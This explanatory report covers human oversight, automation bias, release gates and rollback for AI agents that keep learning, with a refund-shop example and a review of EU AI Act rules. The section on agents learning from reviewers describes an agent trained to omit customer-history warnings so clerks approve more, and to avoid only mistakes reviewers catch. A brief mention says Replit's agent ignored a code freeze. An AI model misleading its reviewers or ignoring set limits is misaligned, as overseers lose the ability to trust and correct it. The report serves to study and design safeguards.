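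Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped them catch the rest, since repairing an error also takes time. Skill probably matters, as beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

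A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

A much larger experiment produced a worse result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command partway through the session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which uses a separate classifier to review commands, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the automated check missed, so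 using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose. A check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, so the catch rate is incomplete without the number of harmless commands blocked, which Anthropic does not give for the experiment. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of constant confirmations, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

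Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Several of the others recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly, as Anthropic's paid testers may have had. A refund clerk falls between these groups, because the clerk knows the work but is unlikely to lose anything personally when a false claim gets through.

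### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people treat agents in their ordinary work, which experiments can't show. It uses records from Claude Code and from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

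Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. People unhappy with the agent may have left long before their 750th session, so the remaining users could be unusually trusting.

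Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from the other companies' software. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

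By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of its requests for permission, and 62% had switched these requests off or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. But users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks.

### Earned trust or inattention

A high approval rate can mean that the agent has earned its users' trust or that they have stopped reading what they approve. Anthropic has offered both explanations. In February it described a steady build-up of trust, and in August it described reflexive clicking.

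The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who hardly looks might approve just as many. The difference is in how they handle the dangerous command. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands, not far below the 97% of all commands that ordinary users approve. The comparison is rough because the testers were not ordinary users, but it suggests inattention.

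Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this decline may reflect differences between people, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Trust can also lead to inattention, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to trust the agent and may then stop reading. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing a good job.

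That habit is more reasonable with a frozen agent than with one that is still learning. A learning agent may have changed since people came to trust it, as the simulated customer-service agent did.

The high rejection rate for plans, 39%, suggests that people pay more attention when they have few decisions to make and understand what is at stake. That would be a reason to have the shop's manager judge versions rather than have clerks judge every refund. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the job, so the rate doesn't show how well they spot dangerous plans.

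### Reviewing 2,000 decisions a day

Reviewing all of the shop's 2,000 daily decisions at one minute each takes 33 hours, more than four clerks can work in a full day. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of cases, it makes 20 a day. If the clerks catch 80% of these, four still pass. About 12 would pass if the clerks did no better than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, and about 17 if they caught mistakes at the rate of Anthropic's testers. Neither study involved refunds, so these figures only illustrate how much depends on the catch rate.

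The work is also monotonous, since each clerk sees a mistake only once every 100 minutes on average. Clerks sometimes reject correct decisions too. If they reject 2% of correct decisions, they block about 40 a day while stopping 16 bad ones.

Reviewing a tenth of the decisions takes 3.3 hours, but the number of mistakes it catches depends on which tenth the shop picks. Suppose the 200 riskiest claims, judged by their size and the customer's history, contain 12 of the 20 mistakes, and the riskiest 150 contain 10.

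| What clerks review | Hours a day | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 decisions | 33.3 | 16 | 4 |
| A random 200 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| The riskiest 200 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| The riskiest 150 and a random 50 of the rest | 3.3 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

Random sampling prevents few mistakes, but it measures the agent's overall error rate. Checking 200 randomly chosen decisions a day for 30 days gives a sample of 6,000, enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about a quarter of a percentage point if the checks are accurate. A single day's sample is far too small for that, and has about a one in eight chance of containing no mistakes.

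Risk-based review catches six times as many mistakes in the same time, but the shop learns nothing about the other 1,800 decisions. If the agent begins to approve false claims for small sums, the clerks will keep checking large ones and not notice. The mixed arrangement misses 1.4 more mistakes each day than pure risk-based review, but it gives the shop some chance of noticing problems in claims it considers safe. For a learning agent, that is probably worth the extra mistakes, since its next mistakes may not resemble its earlier ones.

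Few large companies seem to review everything their analytics agents produce. MIT Technology Review Insights surveyed 400 senior data and technology executives in July and August 2026, and only 24% said they could evaluate all the insights from these agents. Most decided what to evaluate case by case, by risk or when they had the resources, according to Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*.

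### What companies report

Surveys show that people still check much of what agents do, though the surveys measure this in different ways. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports that a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verified more than two thirds of agents' decisions. In a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about AI in network management, 60% used AI recommendations that a person had to put into effect, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions. The analyst who ran it says the share allowing autonomous actions was usually about 20% in his earlier surveys, according to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*.

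VentureBeat's monthly surveys in 2026 seem to show the opposite trend. VentureBeat asked organisations whether they allow certain changes to live systems on the basis of automated tests alone, or plan to within a year. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allow or plan to allow such changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

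The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that use such agents. Renascence gives July's total as 108. If both had been random samples of about 110 organisations, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

Neither survey used a random sample. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two groups were separate, so the surveys can't show that any one company changed its mind. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. That difference doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among decision-makers. The groups may have differed in other ways that nobody measured.

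Other answers suggest that they did. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the past twelve months and then caused a failure that customers noticed, up from 49% in July. The two surveys cover eleven of the same twelve months, so a 12-point rise would be surprising if the organisations were similar. Trust in automated tests also changed abruptly. Machine Learning Times reports that 5% of organisations fully trusted them in the previous survey, and VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* says this share nearly tripled from June to July, while the failure rate hardly changed.

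July looks unusually high compared with the earlier survey, which found 66% allowing or planning changes without human review. That 66% may be a share of all respondents, and the August figure would be 47% if calculated the same way. A decline over the summer is plausible either way, but its size is uncertain, and the surveys don't show what caused it.

Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports a survey of 200 senior leaders, nearly all of whom named conditions under which they would let agents change live systems by themselves. The question's wording may overstate their willingness, because a leader who would never allow this in practice can still name a condition, such as perfect reliability. Caylent also sells cloud services and has an interest in showing that customers are ready.

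Surveys of whether people can stop an agent are less reassuring. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), based on 260 respondents at large organisations, reports that 82% of senior leaders claimed clear authority to intervene. But 36%, apparently of the engineers and technical staff who build the agents, could not disable or roll back a failing one within minutes. Among leaders, 62% said their organisation had automated rollback or an emergency switch, compared with 52% of builders. Monte Carlo sells monitoring tools, as does Splunk, whose survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals found that 38% of organisations had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Some supervisors with a working switch may still not know when to use it, because more than half of Splunk's respondents had no way to measure whether agents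 correctly diagnosed faults, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026).

### When the agent learns from its reviewers

None of the experiments described here let the agent learn from the people who checked it, but this happens in practice. Snowflake reports that analysts now spend part of their time feeding corrections back into their systems, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. When an agent learns from its reviewers, each approval both allows an action to go ahead and trains the agent for next time.

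Suppose the refund agent earns 1 point when a clerk approves its decision and loses 1 when a clerk refuses. Of its 20 daily mistakes, the clerks refuse 16 and approve four. The agent learns to avoid the kinds of mistake that clerks notice, and after some months only the other four remain. Its error rate has improved from 1% to 0.2%, but the clerks still spend 33 hours a day on reviews that no longer catch anything, and each remaining mistake still earns the agent a point. If those mistakes are false claims with convincing photographs, the reward does nothing to discourage the agent from approving them. The manager sees an approval rate close to 100% and may conclude that the agent has earned trust.

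The agent may also influence the clerks through the summaries it writes. Suppose clerks approve 60% of doubtful refunds when the summary mentions that the customer has claimed five times this month, and 95% when it doesn't. The agent earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points with the fuller summary and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 with the shorter one. Training would favour leaving out the warning, even though nobody told the agent to mislead anyone. The shop can reduce this risk by showing clerks the customer's history directly from its records.

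Rewards can distort escalation in the same way. If passing a case to a clerk earns 0 points, the agent scores best by escalating whenever it expects less than a 50% chance of approval. If the shop wants fewer interruptions and deducts half a point for each escalation, that threshold falls to 25%, and the agent decides many more doubtful cases itself. In both cases, the agent estimates the chance that a clerk will approve, which is not the same as the chance that the decision is right. Agents do learn such habits from live rewards. Cursor's agent, for example, began to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

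Better reviewers would help. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people judging the answers of a usually correct AI system, suggests training models on the methods of the most successful judges. Even the best judges would still miss some mistakes. The shop could find some of those later, for example when a supposedly broken item comes back intact, and use these outcomes to correct the approvals in its training data.

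*VITAL* treats human review as a control whose effectiveness has to be tested directly. The shop can test its clerks by planting false claims among the real ones and blocking payment on the planted ones. If the clerks catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. With a learning agent, the shop has to repeat the test with new kinds of false claim, preferably modelled on those that recently got through. It also has to keep the planted claims out of the training data, because the clerks will approve some of them and the agent would learn from those approvals.

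## Proposed release checks and rollback procedures

Because reviewers miss mistakes, several engineers propose setting fixed conditions that a new version must meet and preparing steps to remove it if it fails. A bank has used one such procedure with live customers, and researchers have simulated others, but the rest are supported only by argument.

### From candidate to committed version

Lonkar proposes four states for an update that an agent generates for itself. The update starts as a candidate, which nobody may change. It becomes audit-passed once it meets a statistical test on fresh cases and a list of mandatory checks. It then does limited live work as a canary, and the system commits it as the lasting version only if that goes well. If the update fails at any stage, the system keeps or restores the current version.

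The mandatory checks cover conditions the agent must meet however good its average results are, such as which tools it may use, which data it may read and whose approval it needs. Lonkar does not want a trained classifier to be the only safeguard where a violation would be unacceptable. In the refund shop, the ban on paying out during a dispute should be one of these mandatory checks.

To pass the statistical test, the candidate must beat the current version by a margin set in advance on at least one main objective, such as the share of correct decisions. It must also stay within a set tolerance of an older reference version's performance, or exceed it, on each protected ability, such as handling claims in Spanish. Both versions in each comparison decide the same claims, so differences in difficulty between claims affect the results less.

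An automatic evaluator, perhaps another language model, may do the scoring, and an update can change the agent's style in a way that earns it undeserved points. Lonkar therefore requires a second sample for each candidate, on which a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of clerks, also scores the decisions. This sample shows how far the evaluator overrates the candidate. The lower limit for the true improvement is

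L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − b − √(8 ln(1/e)/m).

Here d is the average improvement on n claims according to the evaluator, b is the average overrating on m other claims, and e is the accepted chance of error for each of the two margins.

Suppose the evaluator finds an improvement of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a sample of 20,000 claims, and overrates the candidate by 0.03 in a second sample of 20,000. With e at 0.5%, the margins are 0.023 and 0.046, so L is 0.021. If the shop requires at least 0.05, the candidate doesn't pass, although the best estimate of its improvement is 0.09. Lonkar calls this result inconclusive, and the shop keeps its current version. At one minute per claim, the clerks will have spent 333 hours on the second sample.

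### The cost of testing many versions

As the calculation for repeated updates showed, a gate with a fixed risk of error will eventually let a bad version through. Lonkar avoids this by dividing a total risk of, say, 5% among all future candidates. The first candidate gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many candidates follow. The count of candidates does not restart after a rejection or a rollback.

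Smaller shares require larger samples. For a test with three measures and a candidate that exceeds the required margin by ten percentage points, Lonkar gives sample sizes of 84,564 cases per measure for the first candidate, 158,247 for the tenth and 231,929 for the hundredth. Even if the same claims served all three measures, the refund shop would need 42 days to collect enough for its first candidate, and a year's 730,000 claims would cover only six candidates.

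These figures are cautious because the formula assumes that scores vary as widely as possible. Two versions of a refund agent will agree on most claims, so most of the score differences are zero. Lonkar mentions methods that use the actual variation, and they could need far fewer claims.

As it stands, the formula also makes strict protection of existing abilities impractical. With 20,000 claims in each sample, the two margins add up to 6.9 percentage points, so even an exact copy of the reference version would fail if the shop tolerated a loss of only two points. Lonkar's own simulation used a tolerance of 20 points, which few shops would accept for an ability they wanted to protect.

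Harmful candidates in that simulation were 0.10 worse than the current version, but the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, so the harmful ones appeared 0.15 better. A test without the second sample accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and Lonkar's test accepted none. With 5,000 cases in each sample, however, Lonkar's test rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates. In another condition, an unrepresentative second sample gave an estimate of only 0.05 for the overrating, and Lonkar's test accepted a harmful candidate in every run. The shop would face this problem if its clerks checked only simple claims.

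A version that adapts during its trial counts as a new candidate, because the test's guarantee applies only to a version that was fixed before anyone drew its samples. If the agent changes, the old samples are no longer fresh, and the evaluator may overrate the new version by a different amount. A refund agent that learned every night of a two-week canary would produce 14 candidates. If they were the shop's first 14, testing them to the standard above would take about two million claims, or nearly three years of requests.

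During the canary, the shop can limit the budget, the number of requests and tool calls, and which customers and tools are involved. Lonkar also wants a stated stop condition and a named person with the authority to stop the trial. Staff should not run an ordinary 5% significance test every morning and act on the first significant result, because over thirty mornings the probability of a false alarm rises well above 5%. They can instead use a statistical method designed for repeated testing, or set a fixed limit, such as stopping at the second double payment.

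A statistical audit can miss software faults that rarely affect the score. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends four layers of tests and blocking the release if any layer fails. Engineers first test individual parts, such as the code that calls a tool, then the connections between the agent and its tools, then complete tasks, and finally the whole agent in shadow mode. They add each failure found in live use to the test set. The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no results for it and sells some of the testing services it recommends.

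### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* addresses how to decide whether a model needs an update, a step that comes before Lonkar's procedure, which begins once an agent has produced one. It proposes a framework that monitors a model for drift and responds by retraining it, alerting staff or returning to the previous version.

The framework retrains a model only if a detector has reported drift, the true outcomes are available for 70% of the training cases, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If the detector reports drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the framework alerts staff and keeps the current model. Even without a clear sign of drift, it sends an alert if accuracy slips or the inputs look unusual.

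| State | Who decides the cases | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The current model | A retrained model starts its trial |
| First canary stage | The new model decides one case in five | The new model advances after 300 of its cases have known outcomes, or the system rolls back |
| Second canary stage | The new model, while the old one is scored alongside | After 600 cases with known outcomes, the new model replaces the old one or is dropped; a failure causes a rollback |
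| Soft hold, after a poor model | The old model, with retraining blocked | After 1,500 cases, or earlier if accuracy collapses |
| Hard hold, after corrupted data | The old model, with retraining blocked | After 200 clean cases in a row, or 5,000 cases at most |

The system rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one by more than a set margin, or worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also rolls back if inputs are corrupted, such as when a sensor is stuck on one value. The hold on retraining after a rollback depends on the cause, because a model retrained on corrupted data would learn the same errors again, whereas if the model performed poorly on sound data, the drift may be real and urgent.

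One full cycle includes three waits for outcomes, one before retraining and one in each of the two canary stages. If the refund shop needs two weeks to find out whether a claim was honest, these waits alone take six weeks, and a new kind of fraud could start and end in that time.

The researchers tested the framework on 13 streams of recorded data, five of which they had altered to include known drift or faults. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was only as large as the loss from one wrong prediction, simpler policies that retrained on a schedule or at every sign of drift had the best average score on every stream except one without drift, where there was a tie.

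The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat both simple policies and a model that never changed, but only when the cost of retraining fell within a certain range. On one stream, that range was 41 to 1,013 times the cost of a wrong prediction. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60 and retraining costs $6,000, the ratio is 100, which is within that stream's range but below the ranges for the other three.

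In these tests, removing the canary, and with it every rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. When the researchers added the canary to a simple retraining policy, it caused an average of 57 rollbacks per run on one stream, and many of the rejected models would have been useful. When the researchers subtly corrupted the data on a stream of 539,000 predictions, rollbacks occurred in most runs, but the framework still scored about 26,000 points below a policy of retraining at every sign of drift.

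These results are important for a business that makes low-stakes, independent predictions, but less relevant to a refund agent. The score counts all wrong predictions equally, while a wrong refund may cost ten dollars or a thousand. The models also only classified recorded cases, so a bad model could not attract false claims or pay someone twice. A canary release is useful mainly because it limits this kind of harm.

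### When the old model no longer fits

The same experiments show how badly an old model can perform after conditions change. On one stream of insect-sensor data, a model that was never updated was right in 17% of cases, while a model retrained on a schedule was right in 54%. Rolling back to the old model because of a fault in the retrained one would have made matters much worse.

A rollback can also leave the old model in place for too long. In a follow-up test, the researchers corrupted the data, restored them for 500 cases and then introduced a real change. A simple rule that blocked retraining for 5,000 cases after a rollback kept the old model in use through the change in all 30 runs. The framework's hard hold ended 146 cases before the change, and the framework was 67% accurate over the whole stream, compared with 62% for the simple rule. The researchers designed this stream to show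 the effect, and note that both methods would still have been blocking retraining if the change had come 200 cases earlier.

Before rolling back, the refund shop should compare what each version's mistakes cost, not just how many it makes. Last year's version may never have seen a claim for a wardrobe, so suppose it would now be wrong on 400 claims a day, while the faulty new version is wrong on 300. If the old version's mistakes cost 10 dollars each, mostly by sending claims to a clerk unnecessarily, and the new version's mistakes pay out 60 dollars each, the old version costs 4,000 dollars a day and the new one 18,000. The shop should then roll back, even though the old version is less accurate. To make this comparison, the shop has to keep scoring the old version on current claims, whereas Knight Capital restored old code without checking that it could handle the new orders.

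### Staged release at a bank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, releases its customer-support agents. A new version first handles between 1% and 5% of traffic. Staff watch the error rate, the share of conversations passed to staff, the share of customers who solve their problem without staff, and customer satisfaction in a survey right after the conversation.

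Customer satisfaction alone would be a misleading measure, because an agent can improve its ratings by passing every difficult customer to a person. In live A/B tests of the agent that answers questions about missing bank cards, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and the share of problems solved without staff rose by 29. Satisfaction was still ten points lower than with expert staff. In debt management, satisfaction rose by 40 points but remained nearly 24 points lower than with expert staff.

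The first version of the card agent could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could track deliveries and order a replacement card, so much of the gain may come from these new tools.

The agent hands a conversation and its full history to a person if the request falls outside the agent's written procedures, the agent can't retrieve the data it needs, or its confidence is low.

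Before each live trial, the team scored the versions on test conversations and dropped the weak ones. Among the card agent's versions, those with fewer failures in these tests also earned better customer ratings. This result supports using such tests as a release gate, although it comes from only about ten closely related versions of one agent.

These are the only live results from real customers among the proposals here. They are stronger evidence for the agents than for the staged release, because Nubank did not compare staged release with releasing a version to everyone at once. The description of the rollout also gives no thresholds at which staff would withdraw a version. Nubank's staff edit and release each version, so the results don't cover agents that learn as they work.

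A start at 1% also needs a lot of traffic, since it would give the refund shop only 20 requests a day.

### What has to go back together

Restoring an agent's weights may not restore its behaviour. Alenezi defines a version as a combination of code, data, the calculations that turn raw data into inputs, weights, prompts and the software environment. Engineers need all of these from the same version to reproduce past behaviour. Lonkar adds memory, tools and the limits on what the agent may do to this list, and recommends storing instructions for converting data back to older formats.

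| Part | What can happen if the shop restores everything else |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model still favours the bad rule, even without a note that contains it |
| Instructions | The old model receives instructions written for another model |
| Memory | The old model reads the harmful note and repeats the mistake |
| Data pipeline | The old model receives 6,000 cents where it expects 60 dollars |
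| Permissions | The old model can pay out sums that the shop allowed only because the new one seemed better |
| Routing | Some customers still reach the faulty version |

Nubank versions its agents' instructions, procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory separately, so engineers can change or restore one part at a time. Gupta and colleagues say that changing one step does not require retesting all the instructions. Alenezi's definition suggests more caution, since behaviour depends on the whole combination of parts. Five parts with four versions each allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will have run.

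When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, its agent stopped looking up customer data before answering. Its instructions didn't explicitly require this step, which GPT-4.1 had inferred from context. Nubank fixed the problem by adding one instruction, and it reruns all its tests before any change of model.

### Payments and messages

A rollback does not undo payments or messages, so the shop needs compensating actions for them. Lonkar advises identifying irreversible actions before the agent gets access to them, and applying stricter controls to them. For example, the shop can do very little after sending one customer's address to another customer.

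Snapshots, which are dated copies of the agent's memory and other stored data, let the shop undo internal changes. The shop needs to take them often enough to have one from just before a fault began. It also needs to log the agent's outside actions so it can find those taken after that point. Nubank logs every tool call with its inputs and outputs, and designs actions so that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, if a payment request carries a unique number, the payment service can detect a repeat and avoid paying twice.

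The shop can also hold each refund for, say, 24 hours, so that staff can cancel any they find to be wrong in that time. Honest customers wait a day longer, and a fault that takes three days to find will still cost two days of payments. The shop also has to delay the message telling the customer about the refund, or it will cancel refunds it has already promised.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists further safeguards for agents, including budgets, access limited to what the task requires, and ways for staff to approve actions or take over. A spending limit works best if the payment service enforces it. An instruction to the agent is weaker because the agent can ignore it, as Replit's agent did with the code freeze.

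Finally, the shop needs a fallback to decide claims while the agent is off. Alenezi suggests simple rules, stored answers or a simpler model. Lonkar wants rollback to be a tested procedure, and the shop can rehearse it by running the old program for an hour each month, on about 83 requests, and timing the switch. In the cooling trials, the fixed rules ran the plants every second day, so the fallback was in regular use. The robot-arm simulation also suggests that checking in advance whether the old version still works is helpful.

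| Proposal | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release to 1–5% of traffic, with handover to staff (Gupta and colleagues) | Live results | No comparison with a release to everyone at once |
| Choice between retraining, alert and rollback (*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*) | Simulation on recorded data | Models that classify but do not act |
| Statistical audit of each update (Lonkar) | Mathematical proof and simulation with invented scores | No trial with a real agent |
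| Restoring all parts together (Alenezi, Lonkar) | Argument alone | No measurement of how often partial rollbacks fail |
| Four layers of tests (AWS) | Argument alone | No figures on the faults each layer catches |
| Budgets, narrow access and takeover by staff (Qi and colleagues); compensating actions (Lonkar) | Argument alone | No measurement of the losses they prevent |

### A rollback on day three

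Suppose the refund agent writes notes while it works and retrains every night on the day's cases. On Monday at 10 a.m. it saves a note that customers who mention a birthday are honest and that everyone else must send a photograph. On Wednesday morning, a clerk checking a random sample finds two refunds for supposed birthday presents with no evidence of damage, and by noon the clerk has found the note.

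The supervisor first blocks the agent's key at the payment service, which stops new payments whatever the agent does. The supervisor then freezes all pending refunds and messages, switches off note-taking and that night's retraining, and sends new requests to the old program, which decides 1,700 requests a day by fixed rules and leaves 300 to clerks, who need five hours for them. Before anyone restores anything, an engineer copies the faulty weights, the notes and the logs for the investigation.

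Tuesday's version can't serve as a replacement, because Monday night's training included Monday's bad decisions. The shop restores Sunday's weights and Sunday night's memory snapshot. It also lowers the agent's payment limit from the 200 dollars it set on Monday to 100 dollars. But it keeps the instructions for furniture returns that it added on Tuesday, when it began selling furniture. Sunday's model has never run with Tuesday's instructions, so the combination is a new candidate by Lonkar's standard. The shop keeps using the old program while it tests the combination.

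To find the claims that the faulty version got wrong, the shop runs the roughly 4,170 claims since Monday at 10 a.m. through the restored version without paying anyone. Clerks then check the 240 claims on which the two versions disagree. The faulty version was right on 125 of them, which leaves 115 that need action.

| Mistake | Claims | Amount | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund, still on hold | 50 | $3,000 | Cancels the payment and sends the customer a clerk's decision |
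| Wrong refund, already paid | 40 | $2,400 | Corrects its accounts, and asks for the money back only if there is clear evidence of fraud |
| Honest claim refused | 25 | $1,000 | Pays the customer and apologises |

The 24-hour delay saved 3,000 dollars, but the shop's spending limit saved nothing because it was too high to catch the wrong refunds. It allowed 36,000 dollars a day, while the shop normally pays out 30,000 and the wrong refunds never exceeded 2,400 a day. A separate limit on refunds without evidence would have worked better. If these refunds normally came to 400 dollars a day and the limit was 1,000, Monday's extra 1,200 would have stopped the agent on the first day. The comparison between the two versions misses claims that both got wrong, so the true loss may be higher.

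The shop also needs to correct its training data. The 90 wrong refunds are probably stored with ratings of 5, and if they stay in the data, the next retraining will teach the agent the same rule again. The shop first excludes all 4,170 cases from training, because other decisions may have followed the note in ways the comparison did not reveal. It later returns some of the checked claims to the training data with corrected rewards and keeps the other checked claims as test cases for future versions. It also corrects the customers' histories, because a record of three approved refunds could make a fourth false claim look trustworthy.

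Even after the data is cleaned, the reward still favours approving small claims, whether true or false. The shop therefore gives a score of −3 to every refund that staff later find to be wrong, whatever the customer's rating. This helps only with the false claims that staff discover, so the random checks have to continue.

Customers may also have told their friends about the birthday trick. If so, the restored version will face more false birthday claims than it did on Sunday, and testing it on last week's claims is no longer enough. The shop adds new examples to the test, runs the restored version in shadow mode on current requests, and then gives it a tenth of the live claims with note-taking and retraining still off. The shop switches learning back on last, after a version trained on the cleaned records has passed the same tests.

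## Official rules on testing, change and shutdown

The refund shop can choose its own release gates, but some businesses have to follow official rules on how they test, change and stop automated systems. The EU's AI Act covers uses such as hiring and lending, and an older EU regulation covers automated trading. In the United States, makers of medical devices can get software changes approved in advance. None of these regimes bans learning after release. They differ mainly in their criteria for which changes need new tests.

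### Who has to follow the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One group is systems for listed purposes, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other is AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, it only does preparatory work for a decision, but not if it profiles people.

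Most of the learning agents described so far, including those that price petrol, order stock and write code, appear to fall outside these groups. Agents that match drivers with riders are a less clear case, because employment is on the list. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it could be if the shop also used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 15. Article 43(4), on changes to a system, is in a later section. But the assessment it requires checks whether a system meets the postponed requirements, so the article will probably have little effect until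 those requirements apply.

### Oversight and feedback loops

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

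Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since people in experiments often approved dangerous actions. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is still difficult to define. One way to measure it would be to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch.

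Which state is safe depends on the system. A company can stop a program that ranks job applicants and let the applications wait, but if it stops a program that controls a power grid, something else has to take over immediately. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and a fallback controller would be one such plan.

Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Companies must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. Suppose a retailer's hiring agent learns from which new employees stay for a year. If it rejects everyone without shop experience, it gets no data on whether such people would have stayed, so later versions are likely to reject them too. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for preventing this,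 but the retailer could interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random and add the results to the training data.

### Changes planned in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it is made after release, was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

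Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A hiring agent could therefore retrain every Sunday without a new assessment each time, as long as the documentation covers the resulting changes.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. The retailer then becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The paper also describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify. CERRE is a research centre whose series on the Act has had support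 or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

| Change | Why it might need a new assessment |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its jobs | It affects more people, in jobs nobody assessed it for |
| It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
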